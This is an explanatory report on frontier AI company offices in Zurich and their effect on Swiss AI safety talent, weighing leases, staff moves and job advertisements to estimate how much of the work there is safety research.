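# Frontier AI company research offices in Zurich and their effect on local AI safety talent

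## Zurich's universities, the AI companies and the dispute over talent

Zurich, Switzerland's largest city, is one of the European centres of AI research. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices there, according to *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) in the Swiss IT trade magazine Netzwoche. OpenAI and Anthropic arrived around the end of 2024, largely for the local talent. Anthropic called Zurich a "top hub for research talent", as quoted in Swissinfo's *How US heavyweights can help grow the Swiss AI sector*. Much of that talent comes from two universities, ETH Zurich in the middle of the city and EPFL in Lausanne, a little over two hours away by train.

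Switzerland has more AI researchers and inventors per head than any other country, at 110.5 per 100,000 inhabitants, according to the Stanford AI Index for 2026. The figure is cited by Greater Zurich Area, an agency that markets the region to foreign companies. It amounts to roughly 10,000 people in a country of about nine million. Presumably only a small minority of them work on AI safety, so a few hires can matter a good deal. People in Switzerland disagree about whether the American offices add to the country's expertise or reduce it.

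### What counts as safety work

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current ability. OpenAI is one, and so is Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind, which has researchers in Zurich. IBM fits the definition poorly, though Swiss press reports tend to group it with these companies as "Big Tech". A graduate's move to IBM's Zurich laboratory is therefore weak evidence about the frontier companies.

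Safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or goals their makers did not intend. One example is an experiment that tests whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it. Product safety work aims more narrowly to make a particular company's released models refuse, filter or withstand harmful use, for example by building a filter that catches requests for nerve-agent recipes in one chatbot. The two overlap, since a good filter can start from a research finding. But people outside the company can usually build on a published experiment, while they usually can't access the filter.

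Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as finish longer programming tasks. The same person may do capabilities research and safety research in the same week, which is one reason a company's headcount is a poor measure of its safety effort.

Independent safety research is safety research done outside the companies that build frontier models, at universities, non-profits, public bodies or other firms. For example, an ETH doctoral student might get past a commercial chatbot's safeguards and publish the method. Safety talent means people trained to do safety research, whether or not they now do it, so the same student would still count after taking a job on Google's advertising systems.

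Policy capacity is the ability of a government and its advisers to understand AI, write rules for it and check compliance. The Swiss communications ministry needed this capacity in 2024 to work on recommendations in response to the European Union's AI Act. It will need more because Switzerland is hosting the next global AI summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### The universities and their AI centres

ETH Zurich is a public science and engineering university founded by the federal government in 1854. In 2025 it had about 27,000 students, some 4,300 of them doctoral students. EPFL is its younger and smaller counterpart in French-speaking western Switzerland. EPFL's *Annual Report 2025* gives a combined total of around 18,000 students and staff, and its *Doctorate* page lists 2,465 doctoral candidates in 2025–26, only 11.6% of them from Switzerland. The "Swiss talent" in the newspapers consists largely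 of foreigners who came to Switzerland to study.

The ETH AI Center connects professors across the university who work on or with AI. It opened with 29 professors as core members and the machine-learning researcher Andreas Krause as chairman, according to *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* by ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories. By late 2024, ETH Zurich's advertisement for fellowships at the centre listed more than 110 professorships, from all sixteen ETH departments and five outside research groups. The earlier figure covers only core members, so the centre may not have grown as fast as the two numbers suggest. Each postdoctoral fellow has two supervisors from different fields. The centre also acts as an incubator for start-ups and promotes work with industry, according to ETH Foundation's *ETH AI Center*.

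EPFL also has an AI centre, which housed 1,000 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2024, according to Swissinfo. That year the two universities announced the Swiss National AI Institute, a joint body to guide AI research, education and innovation across the country. Its activities include a call for joint seed projects with the National University of Singapore, which is listed among the events of EPFL's AI centre.

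The best-known product of the partnership between the two universities is a language model called Apertus. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as part of the Swiss AI Initiative, which the universities launched in 2023, and says its developers work on Alps, a public supercomputer. EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* (2025) describes a network of over 200 AI experts around this effort. Training a language model is mostly capabilities research under the definitions above, even when its makers care about trustworthiness. But Apertus is fully open, so independent researchers can examine its inner workings in ways that the owners of closed models don't allow.

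### The case for the offices and the case against

Supporters of the offices argue that some of ETH's best graduates would move to San Francisco if the companies hired only there. An office in Zurich lets them stay, and those who stay can supervise interns, give talks, or leave the company after a few years and start something nearby.

Daniel Naeff, who heads innovation and entrepreneurship at the ETH AI Center, makes a version of this argument in an essay for Greater Zurich Area, calling the region a place "where talent chooses to stay, grow, and lead". Naeff wants Switzerland both to welcome any company willing to invest and to spend equally heavily on local research and training, and thinks that either policy would fail without the other. Naeff concedes that "not everyone benefits equally" when talent and companies come in from abroad. Naeff knows the scene well, but Greater Zurich Area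 exists to attract companies, and the essay has no figures on how many people stay.

Google gave the ETH AI Center 500,000 francs in 2026 and supported three doctoral researchers with funding and mentors, according to an NZZ report cited by Netzwoche. The big American companies also offer internships to ETH researchers. Universities and companies have plenty of ordinary contact as well. ETH Zurich's *Global Lecture Series* (2026) lists a public conversation between Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and ETH professor Ana Klimovic on 10 December 2026. In ETH Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI*, an interviewee from IBM says universities and industry should work together on the question of trust in AI algorithms.

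Google's gift of half a million francs is about 0.025% of ETH's yearly budget. It is also less than the 680,000 francs a year that Anthropic offers at the top of its Zurich pay range, according to *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026). Google's support for ETH may well go beyond this one gift. But if the companies give back anything like what they take, most of it has to come through other kinds of spillover, meaning benefits that reach people outside the company, such as shared knowledge, training or new firms.

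Critics see the same hiring as a loss of public investment to private employers. According to an account relayed by Netzwoche, graduates who could have built Swiss AI technology go to firms such as Google or IBM instead, and Krause, the head of the ETH AI Center, confirms the trend. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) puts the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025, and mentions a reported offer from Meta to a single researcher of $250 million over four years. That offer is an extreme case from the American market and a poor guide to ordinary pay in Zurich, but universities and federal offices can't match the ordinary pay either.

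The complaint is more serious when it concerns safety, because someone outside the companies has to check what they claim about their own models, and the companies want to hire the people who can do that.

But graduates leaving for industry is not by itself a sign of a problem. EPFL awarded 450 doctorates in 2025 and has 378 professors, so most of those graduates were never going to become professors there. EPFL reports that 67.4% of doctoral careers, across all fields, are in industry. Some of the hiring also takes no one from the universities. Swissinfo reported, for example, that OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office. To make their case, the critics have to show that the frontier companies take people who would otherwise have done independent safety research or advised the government.

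Much of the Swiss argument is about digital sovereignty, the country's ability to run its own technology without depending on foreign firms, rather than AI safety. A graduate who leaves the Apertus team to do safety research at Anthropic is a loss for Swiss sovereignty but possibly a gain for safety research, while one who leaves a university safety group for a Swiss robotics start-up has the opposite effect. Complaints about sovereignty are therefore only indirect evidence about safety talent.

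### Two meanings of "brain drain"

Brain drain is a lasting loss of skilled people, but the Swiss debate uses the phrase both for people leaving the country and for people leaving public for private work. A graduate who joins Google in Zurich leaves independent research but stays in Switzerland. One who joins an independent safety non-profit in California does the opposite. The NZZ calls the recruitment a brain drain because, it says, Switzerland loses its best minds to foreign countries, yet some of the jobs it refers to are in the companies' Swiss branches. This makes sense if working for an American firm counts as being abroad, but it is confusing as a description of where people live.

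Startupticker's *High share of Swiss alumni working for start-ups abroad* covers the loss of talent to other countries and attributes it partly to foreign students who come to Switzerland for a degree and then leave. An office in Zurich may be the reason those students stay. Schneier on Security's piece covers the move from universities to companies, where the same office looks like the problem. Both sides can be right, since the offices could keep people in Switzerland and also take them out of independent research.

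Someone who spends three years at a company and returns to a professorship with a better understanding of how frontier models work is not a lasting loss in either sense. Joining a company doesn't necessarily end a person's safety research either, since some company staff do safety research with access to models that outsiders never get, but the person does lose their independence, at least until they leave.

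### What each side should expect to find

Most of the disagreement is about where a graduate would have worked if the Zurich office had not existed. Nobody can observe that directly, but each position implies things that someone could observe.

| | If the offices strengthen Swiss safety work | If the offices drain it |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate destinations | Fewer AI graduates move abroad, and some company staff later return to universities or public bodies | Fewer graduates with safety training enter universities, non-profits or government, and few return |
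| Joint work | Company and university researchers publish more safety research together | Joint work stays rare, or moves towards the companies' own products |
| New organisations | Former company staff found safety groups and firms in Switzerland | Likely founders take company jobs, and existing groups struggle to fill posts |
| Public-sector hiring | Federal offices recruit people with company experience | Technical posts stay open, or officials lean on the companies for advice |

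A large number of ETH graduates at Google Zurich is consistent with both sides' arguments, so it wouldn't settle the dispute. A change in the number of graduates who go abroad or stay in independent safety research would be much more informative. Internships are also ambiguous, because they train students but also serve as long job interviews. According to the NZZ report, Google uses a student developer club to recruit at hackathons, which a supporter could describe as training and a critic as scouting.

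ETH recognised 46 new ventures in 2025, compared with 37 spin-offs in 2024, according to *ETH Zurich sees record number of new companies*. But ETH also began counting start-ups that do not rely on its research findings in 2025, which may account for some or all of the rise. New AI companies also do not necessarily do safety research.

A spokesperson for the Federal Chancellery told Swissinfo that sovereign AI needs continuing spending on staff as well as infrastructure, and doubted whether such spending could last. If federal offices employ few AI specialists, the reason may be a lack of budget for them rather than Anthropic's salaries.

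The NZZ found no exact figures on how many graduates move to the big technology companies, so the remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has flaws. Announcements, leases and reported staff moves give a rough idea of how large the offices are, but not of how many safety researchers work there. Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026), for example, reports only the number of workplaces leased. Job advertisements and published papers are more direct evidence of the work itself, though companies choose what to publish and an advertisement shows only a plan to hire. University records cover hundreds of graduates but seldom separate AI from other fields, and pay figures show the financial incentive to move but not who moved because of it. Histories of particular safety laboratories and start-ups can show who came and who left, but there are few of them, and they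 leave out groups that never got started. Studies of company hiring in other countries can measure effects on universities, but applying them here assumes that Swiss universities would react the same way. Public records list federal posts and budgets but rarely show who turned down a job or what they chose instead.

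## How large the offices are, from announcements, leases and staff moves

Google, which opened its Zurich office in 2004, is by far the largest of the frontier AI companies in the city. It has about 5,000 staff in Switzerland, according to *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting. The Anthropic and OpenAI offices, which feature most in the recent argument about talent, are small by comparison. Anthropic has about 20 people developing AI in the city, and OpenAI's number isn't public.

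It is hard to be more exact than this, because the public figures count different things.

| Company | Latest figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5,000 | All staff in Switzerland, in every kind of job |
| Nvidia | More than 300 | All staff at its Zurich site |
| Apple | Up to 700 | Desks that would fit in a building it has reportedly leased |
| Anthropic | About 150 | Desks that would fit in offices it has reportedly leased |
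| Anthropic | About 20 | People who say on LinkedIn that they develop AI for it in Zurich |
| OpenAI | 1 | Vacancies labelled "Zurich" on its careers page |

Adding these numbers would be meaningless, and comparing them can mislead. Apple's 700 is a guess at how many people a building could hold, while Nvidia's 300 is the number of people who work at its office now.

### Google and Google DeepMind

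The figure of 5,000 dates from early November 2026. IT Reseller's *Google weitet freiwilliges Abfindungsprogramm auch auf die Schweiz aus* gives the same number but draws on the same Reuters report, so it adds little independent confirmation. Neither article gives the number of Google DeepMind staff in Zurich, or of Google employees there who do AI research. The latter number matters most for the dispute over talent, and it seems to be missing from the public record.

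If one in ten of Google's Swiss staff did AI research, it would have 500 AI researchers there, and if one in fifty did, it would have 100. Both fractions are invented to illustrate the possible range. Even the lower one would make Google's research staff about five times as large as Anthropic's team in the city, so ordinary changes in Google's yearly hiring could affect local talent more than the newcomers do.

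Google also merged its two big AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, into Google DeepMind in 2023. A rise in DeepMind's Zurich staff that year could therefore have come from the change of name rather than from hiring. News stories often describe someone as a ten-year veteran of Google DeepMind when the person must have spent much of that time elsewhere in Google.

In 2026 Google tried to shrink some of its Swiss workforce. It announced voluntary exit packages in mid-June and answered applicants by mid-July, and the first people left in August. The package paid one month's salary for each year worked, up to 12 months. One of Reuters's sources said at least four people signed up in a team of roughly 50, but Reuters couldn't establish the total. Google had already laid off more than 200 people in Switzerland in 2023, which led to protests and a walkout.

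The 2026 scheme left out Google DeepMind, according to three people familiar with it, and Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has often named AI as an area where the company wants to keep hiring. So the total number of staff could well fall while the number of AI researchers rises. Some of the people who took the money now have up to a year's salary and long experience at Google, which is a decent basis for starting a company or taking a lower-paid public job. Nobody seems to have published where they went.

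### OpenAI

OpenAI announced in early December 2024 that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai would start its Zurich office. All three came from Google DeepMind. Heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland* reported that Beyer and Kolesnikov had been staff research scientists there and that Zhai had held a more senior research post. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work* reported that the office would first work on multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text.

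The promotion agency Greater Zurich Area called this OpenAI's fifth European office and wrote that the three researchers would lead it together. The agency has a reason to make such openings sound important, but its account mostly holds up. The leadership details came from an internal OpenAI memo that the magazine Wired published, and Heise also lists four earlier offices, in Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels. However, the agency's Chinese-language page on the opening lists Paris and Brussels among the offices OpenAI was still planning, so Zurich may have been the fifth office announced rather than the fifth to open.

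Heise had the impression that OpenAI's other European offices did less to develop new technology. Zurich therefore looked like OpenAI's main research site in Europe, though Heise found it unclear which part of the development work would go there.

Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, the founders of OpenAI's Zurich office, stayed for about half a year. In June 2025 Meta hired all three for its effort to build superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, and an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that they had left, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. OpenAI had welcomed them with a press release and a warm quotation from its senior vice president of research, Mark Chen, but news of their move to Meta came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Companies rarely issue press releases about departures, so a list of offices and their heads based on official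 announcements would still show the three running the Zurich office.

OpenAI kept hiring in Zurich after they left. In the summer of 2026 its careers page listed 750 vacancies, one of which was labelled Zurich. That post was for a research engineer or research scientist in the Data Understanding group. *RE/RS, Data Understanding (MM)*, OpenAI's advertisement for a similar post in San Francisco, says the group prepares the data for large training runs. There may have been more Zurich vacancies, because many entries gave only "2 locations" or "4 locations", but London and Dublin were each named in more than a dozen. OpenAI was also advertising a job in London recruiting AI researchers across Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

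Another vacancy from about the same time suggests that OpenAI planned to use the Zurich office for customer work as well as research. *Forward Deployed Engineer* was for someone to build systems with OpenAI's customers, working in the office three days a week and travelling up to half the time. The person hired might well have a doctorate in machine learning from ETH, and would count as a graduate working at a frontier AI company despite doing no research there.

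None of this gives a headcount, because a stable team might have one open research post whether it has five people or forty.

In February 2026, within fifteen months of the Zurich announcement, OpenAI chose London for its largest research hub outside the United States, according to *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (Bowden, 2026). It already had 30 researchers in London and planned to work on key parts of its frontier models there. If London was already the largest foreign research site, Zurich had fewer than 30 researchers. This is only weak evidence, because OpenAI planned to expand the London office but gave no target, and another site may have been larger at the time.

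OpenAI would probably have chosen London even if the three Zurich founders had not left, because it wanted to recruit experienced frontier researchers in Europe. Google DeepMind has 2,000 staff in the United Kingdom, and Chen told The Times that OpenAI had hired from DeepMind before.

OpenAI's biggest reported expansion in Europe is in Dublin, where it announced 200 more jobs in October 2026, bringing its planned hiring in Ireland to 450 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). Compared with London and Dublin, Zurich looks like a small specialist site for OpenAI.

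### Anthropic

Anthropic named Neil Houlsby head of its Zurich office on 13 February 2025. Davies reported in *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office* that Houlsby had spent a decade at Google and was a research scientist and manager at Google DeepMind. The Zurich office was Anthropic's third in Europe, after London in 2023 and Dublin in 2024. Houlsby said its purpose was to develop the multimodal abilities of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

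Greater Zurich Area is less reliable here. On its Chinese-language page, the agency says Anthropic is making Zurich the centre of its European business and research. In a 2025 announcement about its European expansion, Anthropic called Zurich "a small research-focused office" and planned to put most of its 100-plus new European jobs in Dublin and London. Anthropic knows its own plans better than the agency does, and if anything it also had a reason to flatter Zurich. The agency's English-language page about Houlsby's appointment is more measured, and its dates agree with Davies's. According to that page, Zurich was Anthropic's eighth office worldwide.

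By November 2026, about 20 people said on LinkedIn that they worked on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich. About half had joined within the previous six months. Inside IT reported these figures from a count by the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger.

A count like this misses people who have no profile, haven't updated it since changing jobs, or prefer not to attract recruiters. It can also include people who have left but not updated their profile. The Tages-Anzeiger counted people in AI development, so its figure excludes sales, recruiting and administrative staff. Anthropic probably has somewhat more than 20 employees in Zurich, but several times that number would be surprising, because most technical people eventually add a new job at a famous company to their profile.

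The reported lease suggests a much bigger office. The Tages-Anzeiger, citing unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic has taken about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, a former main post office from 1898 in the centre of the city. That would be about two fifths of the office space in the building, which should be ready in the first half of 2027. Property experts think the leased space is enough for around 150 desks.

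Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025) noted in a November 2026 update that Anthropic had declined to comment to the newspaper. Earlier that month, the property firm Colliers had announced that it had let about 2,500 square metres there to an unnamed international technology company. The building, the area and the industry all match, so the newspaper's sources are probably right, but no named person had confirmed the story when it appeared.

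If they are right, Anthropic would have room for more than seven times as many people as the LinkedIn count found. At the recent pace of about ten arrivals every six months, it would need six or seven years to fill the remaining desks. That would mean Anthropic either expects to hire much faster than it has so far or has rented more space than it needs.

Renting too much space would cost Anthropic little. The Tages-Anzeiger estimates the rent at about two million francs a year, based on the advertised price for smaller areas in the building. That is roughly what three people at the top of Anthropic's Zurich pay range earn. Anthropic has also just completed the largest stock-market flotation in history, so it can afford to keep a hundred empty desks in case it needs them. The lease is therefore good evidence that Anthropic means to stay in Zurich and would like the option to grow, but poor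 evidence that 150 people will work there in 2027.

Some of the desks may also go to people who do no research. Bilanz's *So will Anthropic die Schweiz erobern* (2026) describes a Swiss network that Anthropic is building out of "ambassadors", researchers and a subsidiary of the telecommunications company Swisscom. The article opens at an event in Zurich on 1 June 2026 called "Claude Code for Scale", with an audience of researchers, founders, lawyers and chief technology officers. This suggests that Anthropic wants Swiss customers, who would need sales and support staff. The office that Anthropic called "research-focused" in 2025 could house both researchers and commercial staff by the time it moves into the old post office.

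Even 150 researchers would be only about 1.5% of Switzerland's roughly 10,000 AI researchers and inventors. But if 15 of them came from Swiss safety groups, those groups would certainly notice the loss.

### Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Nvidia

Microsoft has two separate AI operations in Zurich that are easily confused. The older one is a laboratory for computer vision and mixed reality, the technology behind headsets that overlay computer images on the real world. It has close links to ETH and predates the current race to build language models. The newer one belongs to Microsoft AI, the division under DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. According to press reports in 2025, Microsoft AI was hiring researchers from Google DeepMind for a Zurich team. The reports are plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic had just recruited from the same place, but they don't establish how large the team became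 or how much of it remains.

A figure for "Microsoft in Zurich" would probably combine both groups with the ordinary sales and engineering staff, so it would be of little use for measuring frontier AI work there. Stanciuc mentions that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in the autumn of 2026, but it isn't clear whether this affected either group.

Apple has reportedly rented about 9,500 square metres in Altstetten, a district in the west of Zurich, with room for up to 700 people (Netzwoche, *Apple mietet Standort in Zürich Altstetten*, 2026). Apple has not commented, and the landlord, a UBS property fund, has confirmed only that it has a new tenant from the international technology industry. Even if the report is accurate, Apple might not add 700 jobs, because it could move existing staff there and give up their old offices. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Apple had expanded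 its Swiss research to catch up in AI and had hired several AI experts from Google for a secret laboratory in Zurich.

Inside IT reports that Meta has also taken new office space in the city. Meta's best-documented AI research hires there are three people from OpenAI.

Nvidia mainly sells chips and is not one of the frontier companies at the centre of this dispute, but it hires from the same universities. It employs more than 300 people near Zurich's main station and wants to expand to about 400, according to Netzwoche's *Nvidia baut seinen Standort in Zürich aus* (2026), though Nvidia hasn't confirmed the plan. The office develops software for simulating and training robots, and most of the new jobs are for roboticists. Nvidia also wants to work more closely with ETH and the University of Zurich. It has about fifteen times as many people in Zurich as Anthropic, going by the LinkedIn count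 for Anthropic. A good part of what the Swiss press calls a drain to "Big Tech" could therefore be roboticists joining Nvidia, whose work there has very little to do with AI safety.

### Why a new office adds few people at first

Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai and Houlsby, who started the OpenAI and Anthropic offices, had all worked on the Vision Transformer at Google. It applies to images the kind of neural network that language models use for text. The two offices therefore grew out of the same line of research, which helps to explain why both companies announced that Zurich would work on multimodal AI.

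Counting hires from the headlines overstates the growth. OpenAI hired three people in December, Anthropic hired one, and Meta later hired the same three people as OpenAI. These American companies made seven hires in about seven months, but the hires involved only four people, all of whom already worked for an American AI company before the first of these offices opened.

When a researcher leaves Google DeepMind for another frontier company's new office in Zurich, the number of frontier AI researchers in the city stays the same. If Google leaves the job empty, the city has gained an office but no researchers. If Google hires someone from Paris or Toronto, Switzerland gains a researcher. If it hires a postdoctoral researcher from ETH, the frontier companies in Zurich gain a researcher but Switzerland does not.

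In the last case, a university loses a postdoc because OpenAI opened an office, even though OpenAI hired nobody from a university. The former postdoc would appear in the statistics as a recruit to Google, which has hired from ETH for two decades, and nobody would connect the move with OpenAI. Critics of the new offices could therefore be right about the effect on universities even if everyone in those offices came from another company. By the same reasoning, the fact that OpenAI employs talented people in Zurich doesn't show that it brought talent to the city.

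It isn't known whether Google filled the four jobs. Google excluded DeepMind from the Swiss buyouts and wants to keep hiring in AI, so it is more likely to have filled them. But companies often don't replace senior researchers one for one, and people like Houlsby are hard to replace at all.

Supporters of the offices say they let people change jobs without leaving Switzerland, a benefit these sums leave out. If Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai would otherwise have gone to California, OpenAI's office kept three researchers in the country for at least half a year without adding anyone to the total. When they moved to Meta, Zurich lost them only if Meta placed them elsewhere.

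Later hires tell us more than the founders about where an office will find its staff. A company can open an office with a few people from a competitor, but it can't keep growing that way to 150, because Zurich has a limited number of experienced frontier researchers and the competitor will start trying to keep its own. Eventually the company has to recruit from abroad or from the universities. The ten or so people who joined Anthropic in Zurich in 2026 are the first group large enough to hint at which of these it will rely on. Most LinkedIn profiles list a person's previous employer and degree, so it would take about an afternoon to look up where they came from.

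## How much of the Zurich work is safety research, from job advertisements and papers

Most of the research jobs that frontier AI companies advertise in Zurich are in capabilities. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have also hired there for product safety. No frontier company seems to have advertised a Zurich post in alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) or interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). Posts for testing models for dangerous abilities also seem to be elsewhere. ETH graduates who want to do this kind of work at a frontier company will mostly have to move to London or the United States.

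### What the companies advertise in Zurich

The table below sorts 37 Zurich job advertisements from four companies by the duties in each advertisement, ignoring team names and company mission statements. The dated advertisements run from April 2025 to September 2026, but most of Microsoft's have no date.

Each post goes in the column that fits its main purpose. Capabilities research includes preparing training data and running the computers. A post counts as safety research only if the work would mainly produce methods or findings about serious harm that apply beyond one product. Other work on making a company's models safer counts as product safety. "Other" covers app development, sales and protecting the company's own computers. A post that appeared on several job sites counts once, and a post open to several cities counts if Zurich is one of them.

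| Company | Capabilities research | Product safety work | Safety research | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

Product safety work makes up 3 of the 37 posts, or about 8%. The share of staff who do this work may differ, because companies take down advertisements when they fill a post, other job sites keep copies of only some of them, and one advertisement can lead to several hires or none. The absence of posts for safety research is more informative, because a company building an alignment team in Zurich would probably have advertised for it at some point in a year and a half, and such an advertisement would have attracted attention.

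Several of the sorting decisions are debatable. Five of Microsoft's 13 capabilities posts are for chips, networks and computing clusters, which many people wouldn't call research. Microsoft advertised its safety post twice, under different job numbers, so there may have been two jobs. One Anthropic post combines capabilities with safety, and another involves training models to defend against hackers. Google DeepMind's *Tech Lead Manager, Freshness and Factuality, GeminiApp, DeepMind* (2026) advertises a job leading work on the Gemini app's factual accuracy, which is a kind of safety if false answers count as harm. Deciding all the doubtful safety cases the other way would give six product safety posts and one safety research post out of 38, with capabilities research still well ahead.

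### Anthropic's pre-training post

Anthropic has advertised for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* to join its Zurich pre-training team, which works mainly on multimodal models. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images or other data, before its developers train it to behave as an assistant.

The person hired would research model design, training algorithms and data processing. They would also run experiments, lead small projects, make the training systems faster and more reliable, and build tools for colleagues. Anthropic lists six sample projects, including comparing variants of the Transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) and spreading a training run over thousands of chips.

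None of these duties is about preventing harm. One sample project is to make interactive visualizations of a model's internals, which overlaps with interpretability. But engineers also use such visualizations to find out why a model is training badly, and that seems the more likely purpose on a pre-training team.

Anthropic mentions safety several times in the advertisement. It wants applicants who have "ambitious goals for AI safety and general progress", and the advertisement opens with the company's mission to build reliable and steerable AI. The mission statement is not evidence that a job involves safety research, because it also opens Anthropic's Zurich advertisements for a *Senior Security Software Engineer, Linux Kernel Security* and, in June 2026, a pre-sales adviser to large companies.

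The promotion agency Greater Zurich Area says on its page *Anthropic in Greater Zurich* that the office focuses on "advancing large-scale AI models' safe and responsible development". The agency's earlier announcement of Houlsby's appointment was more specific, describing multimodal work on language models and the infrastructure for them. That description matches the job advertisement, which is the better evidence because Anthropic would gain nothing by misleading applicants about the work.

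The pre-training post was new in July 2025, and Anthropic was still advertising it in July 2026. The company may have hired several people for it, or may have struggled to find anyone good enough.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* post is harder to classify. Post-training turns the raw model into the product that people use. Its methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from its own judgements of answers against written principles. Anthropic says the work affects the quality, safety and capabilities of Claude. The table lists the post under capabilities research because the duties are mostly about making training work well at large scale. Still, a person in this job could have more influence than most university researchers over how Claude responds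 to dangerous requests.

Anthropic's newest research job in Zurich is *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026). The person hired would build training exercises that make models better at investigating attacks and repairing weaknesses in software. Better defences could prevent serious harm, so there is a decent case for calling this safety research. But Anthropic describes the aim as safely advancing its models' capabilities, and a model that is good at finding weaknesses to repair may also be good at exploiting them.

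Anthropic also advertised Zurich posts for people who respond to attacks on the company. These are ordinary security jobs, but they have some safety value because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety posts

Google DeepMind advertised for an engineer on its Gemini Safety team in Zurich in April 2025, and for a research scientist on the same team in spring 2026. These advertisements are the clearest evidence that a frontier company does safety work in the city.

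According to Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026), the team is accountable for the safety and fairness of the latest Gemini models. The scientist would post-train models that handle text, images, video and sound, and models that act as agents, carrying out tasks on a user's behalf. They would design tests to find gaps in the models' safety and fairness, then plan experiments to close them. They would also make Gemini harder to manipulate, focusing on "high-stakes abuse risks". Google then uses the team's methods in its products, including the Gemini app and Search.

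The work on high-stakes abuse comes closest to safety research as defined here. If Google published a new way to stop people from tricking a model into helping with a serious crime, it could be useful to every other developer. The rest of the job is more closely tied to the product. The scientist is expected to make Gemini "maximally helpful" as well as safe, and might close a gap by building new capabilities. Combining helpfulness and safety can be sensible, since nobody wants a model that refuses every question about chemistry. But it means that even someone with "safety" in their job title spends part of their time on capabilities.

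Google DeepMind requires applicants for the team to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and significant experience of post-training language models. Experience in safety, fairness or alignment is an advantage but not a requirement. The team can therefore recruit from capabilities groups without taking anyone away from independent safety research. But a researcher from a Swiss university safety group who had also trained large models would be close to an ideal candidate.

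The earlier post, *Machine Learning Engineer, Gemini Safety* at Google DeepMind, also concerned the safety and alignment of Gemini as an "end-user product". It was one of 20 vacancies listed on the company's April 2025 careers page *Finding humour in AI*. Three of the vacancies, including this one, were in Zurich, and the other two were for multimodal Gemini models and the Gemini apps.

Google's other Zurich posts are closer to that pair. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) involves training models through conversations about images. Google's *Staff Research, Generative AI, Cloud AI Research, Co-Scientist* (2026) is part of a project on AI that helps with scientific research. Some posts require more experience than new graduates have. For example, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) requires 15 years of experience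 leading a research agenda.

### Microsoft's Superintelligence Team

Most of Microsoft's Zurich advertisements are for its Superintelligence Team. The team's stated aim is "Humanist Superintelligence", by which Microsoft means extremely capable systems that stay under human control and keep to human values.

Microsoft AI's Zurich job advertisements describe work on making AI systems capable. The *Member of Technical Staff, Data Research Engineer* would build multimodal datasets and run experiments to find out which data improve a model. They would consult Microsoft's safety, ethics and governance teams about standards, which suggests that safety is mainly other people's job. The *Member of Technical Staff, AI Multimodal* would train frontier models that handle several kinds of input, and the *Member of Technical Staff, AI Systems Engineer* would work on the company's own AI chips. The advertisement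 for *Member of Technical Staff (RL systems)* mentions training "trustworthy" agents, but the job is to design and run the software that does the training.

The wording of any single advertisement is weak evidence, because advertisements can contain mistakes. Microsoft's Zurich advertisement for a job maintaining its hardware lists exactly the same nine duties as its advertisement for a job designing computer networks, presumably because someone pasted in the wrong list. Both are infrastructure jobs, so this mistake doesn't affect the count.

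The one safety post is Microsoft's *Member of Technical Staff* (2025), for a machine-learning specialist in AI safety. The specialist would work on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, testing language models, trying out ways to collect data and training classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless. This work closely fits the definition of product safety work. Unlike the Gemini Safety advertisement, this one gives no sign that Microsoft cares whether applicants have published research.

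None of OpenAI's Zurich vacancies is a safety post either. They involve preparing training data and working with customers. The *Strategic Delivery Lead, International Public Sector*, who could be based in London, Zurich or Munich, would help governments adopt the company's technology.

### Where the companies put their safety researchers

Anthropic's vacancy list, *Join our team*, had several hundred posts as of April 2026. Four were in Zurich, two for training models and two for responding to security incidents. The alignment research posts were in San Francisco or London. Those in interpretability and on the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, were in San Francisco. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports research by outsiders, offered places only in London, San Francisco, Ontario or remotely in the United States, so a Swiss student would have had to leave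 Switzerland to take part.

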